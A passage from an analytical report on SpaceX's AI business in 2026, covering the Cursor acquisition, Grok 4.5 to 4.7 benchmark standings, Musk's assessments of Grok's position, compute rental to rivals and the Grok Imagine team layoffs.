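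According to Faisal's summary of the Times report, Musk told staff that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores, and warned that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. IT之家 reported that some engineers had to explain every week why they needed the expensive chips they were using.

In November, SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. That rules out a retreat from AI as a business, but SpaceX could fill the new buildings with tenants. The three new flagship models it released between July and September are better evidence that rent was helping to pay for Grok. By November, when SpaceX was cutting one of Grok's best-known features, the case that it was retreating from Grok was stronger than in May.

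According to IT之家, The Times reported that the AI division brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, attributed that share to renting out computing power alone. The first account is more likely to be correct, because the division's revenue also includes X and Cursor.

### The purchase of Cursor

On 21 April, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion later in the year. If it didn't buy Cursor, it would pay the company $10 billion for their joint work. SpaceX announced the all-stock purchase on 16 June, four days after its own shares began trading. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported that the deal closed on 14 August.

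The price was nearly a quarter of the $250 billion at which SpaceX had valued xAI, including X, in February. It also reflected how badly xAI's own coding tools had done. Pearl cites an April Bloomberg report that even xAI employees who liked to write software with AI often used Claude.

Cursor had a popular product, experienced engineers and a large supply of useful data. A coding tool can record what programmers ask for, which suggestions they keep and which they delete. A model trained on such records can learn from real work as well as from finished programs. Musk's auditors had blamed poor training data in March for some of xAI's delays in coding, and Cursor's data was a plausible remedy.

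SpaceXAI and Cursor began working together well before the purchase closed. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor's contribution is hard to separate from that of SpaceXAI's own researchers, who had about ten weeks after Grok 4.3 to work on the model.

Cursor's engineers could only partly replace the people who left in the spring. They knew how to build coding products, while some of xAI's worst losses were in pre-training. The Information also counted 45 departures from Cursor between April and late August, according to Pearl, nearly as many as the roughly 50 it had counted at SpaceXAI by May. Cursor was hiring quickly, though, and its total staff had recently grown. Its co-founder Michael Truell became chief product officer of SpaceX's AI business.

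The purchase also strained Cursor's relations with its suppliers, because its customers could use models from SpaceX's rivals. OpenAI announced in August that it would stop providing its models to Cursor, saying that Musk's companies had violated contracts. Musk had testified in April that xAI "partly" used distillation to develop Grok, training it on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI lifted the restriction on 2 December.

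### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

Grok's progress is easiest to follow through the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines results from about ten tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models improve, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Grok 4.3, for example, scored 53 in April (Artificial Analysis, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3*, 2026), but 38 on the harder version of the index in use by August.

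| Date | Grok model and score | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Grok 4.5: 54 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59; Kimi K3: 57; Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63; Claude Fable 5: 62; GPT-5.6 Sol: about 61 |
| 27 October | Grok 4.7: 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57; GPT-6.1 Sol: 55; Gemini 4 Argon: 50 |

Grok 4.5 was a big improvement in coding, where xAI had been weakest. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 76 on a separate index of coding agents, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Fable 5. It was also much cheaper to run than either. But other companies were improving too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model scoring above 50 by mid-July, up from two in early June.

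Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI trained it longer than Grok 4.5, using what the company called "high-quality engineering data" and an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The company then refined it with sample questions and answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to repeat what worked.

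The result was the closest Grok came to the top in 2026, two points behind Claude Opus 5 and 23 points above Grok 4.3 on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis also found that on long knowledge-work tasks the model needed about half as many steps as Claude Opus 5 and a quarter of the input text. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described the score as essentially even with that of GPT-5.6 Sol Max, OpenAI's model at its highest setting, and Musk as having defied "early obituaries". John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios he wouldn't say SpaceX had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

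Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September with a new base model, the model that pre-training produces. This is the best evidence that SpaceXAI could still do pre-training after losing most of the team in the spring. The departures may still have set the company back, since SpaceX had said in May that it was training Grok 5, but the next three flagship releases were all versions of Grok 4.

Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX also emphasised the model's low cost per task on CursorBench, a coding test. SpaceX now owns Cursor, which created the test, so independent results deserve more weight.

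Grok had clearly lost ground in the Artificial Analysis ranking by 27 October, when a new version of the index was introduced. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50 points. Grok 4.7 therefore scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind the leader. This can't be compared directly with the two-point gap in August because the new version uses different tests.

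Grok still had an advantage on price. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 both cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at iCapital, told Axios that a company does not need the best and most expensive model to succeed. That is a reasonable business case for Grok, but Musk described a different ambition.

### Musk's view of Grok's position

Musk's assessments of xAI changed with his audience. In court in late April, he called it the smallest of the AI companies. In August, he said publicly that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". The model took nearly six weeks to arrive and did not surpass GPT-6 Astra.

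Musk was much gloomier with his own staff. In a speech to Cursor's employees around 15 August, he said his AI company had fallen behind, and reportedly added that Grok desperately needed to catch up and that he wasn't used to losing. He also praised Anthropic, which he had attacked in February. A few days earlier, Grok 4.6 had scored within two points of the best model in the world. He was presumably judging Grok by market share, since he compared it, according to The Information, with Tesla and SpaceX, which he described as dominant in their markets.

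The same month, Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to internal messages seen by the Times. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) was one of many articles that repeated the story in November. Musk also warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their job, and called this a betrayal of the team.

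Musk more likely chose the chat's name to shame his engineers into working harder than to state a strategy. But he is unlikely to have chosen that insult if he saw the rent mainly as a clever way to pay for Grok.

### The layoffs at Grok Imagine

In early November, SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information. A few stayed to keep the tool running. A Chinese summary from 钛媒体, *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, reported that the tool was still open to users but that its future was uncertain without a dedicated team.

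People familiar with the decision said SpaceX's priorities had changed and it was moving resources to AI coding tools and to Grok Bot, a product that uses AI agents to carry out tasks. This fits the purchase of Cursor and Musk's insistence that chips justify their cost. Making video takes a lot of computing power, and many people who used Imagine had never paid for it.

Legal risks may also have played a part, though probably not the main one. Imagine was closely tied to the image scandal in January, and the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people was due to take effect a few weeks after the layoffs. But the only reason given in accounts of the decision is the shift to other products, and SpaceX kept Imagine available, which it probably would not have done if lawsuits were its main worry.

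SpaceX gave up most of the team behind a feature that had helped bring Grok its record downloads ten months earlier, in January. This suggests that the company was not trying to repeat that surge.

### Whether Grok caught up

In May, The Wall Street Journal questioned whether Grok could still catch up with its main competitors. In model quality, that doubt looked too pessimistic by August, when Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's best public model. It looked more reasonable by late October, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models and Grok 4.7 was not among the top five.

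In early December 2026, Grok was a capable and fairly cheap model, some distance behind the leading ones. There is less evidence that it had caught up as a product, because SpaceX had not published a user count since March. SpaceX's AI business, whose largest known customer was Anthropic, had recovered much more convincingly than Grok.
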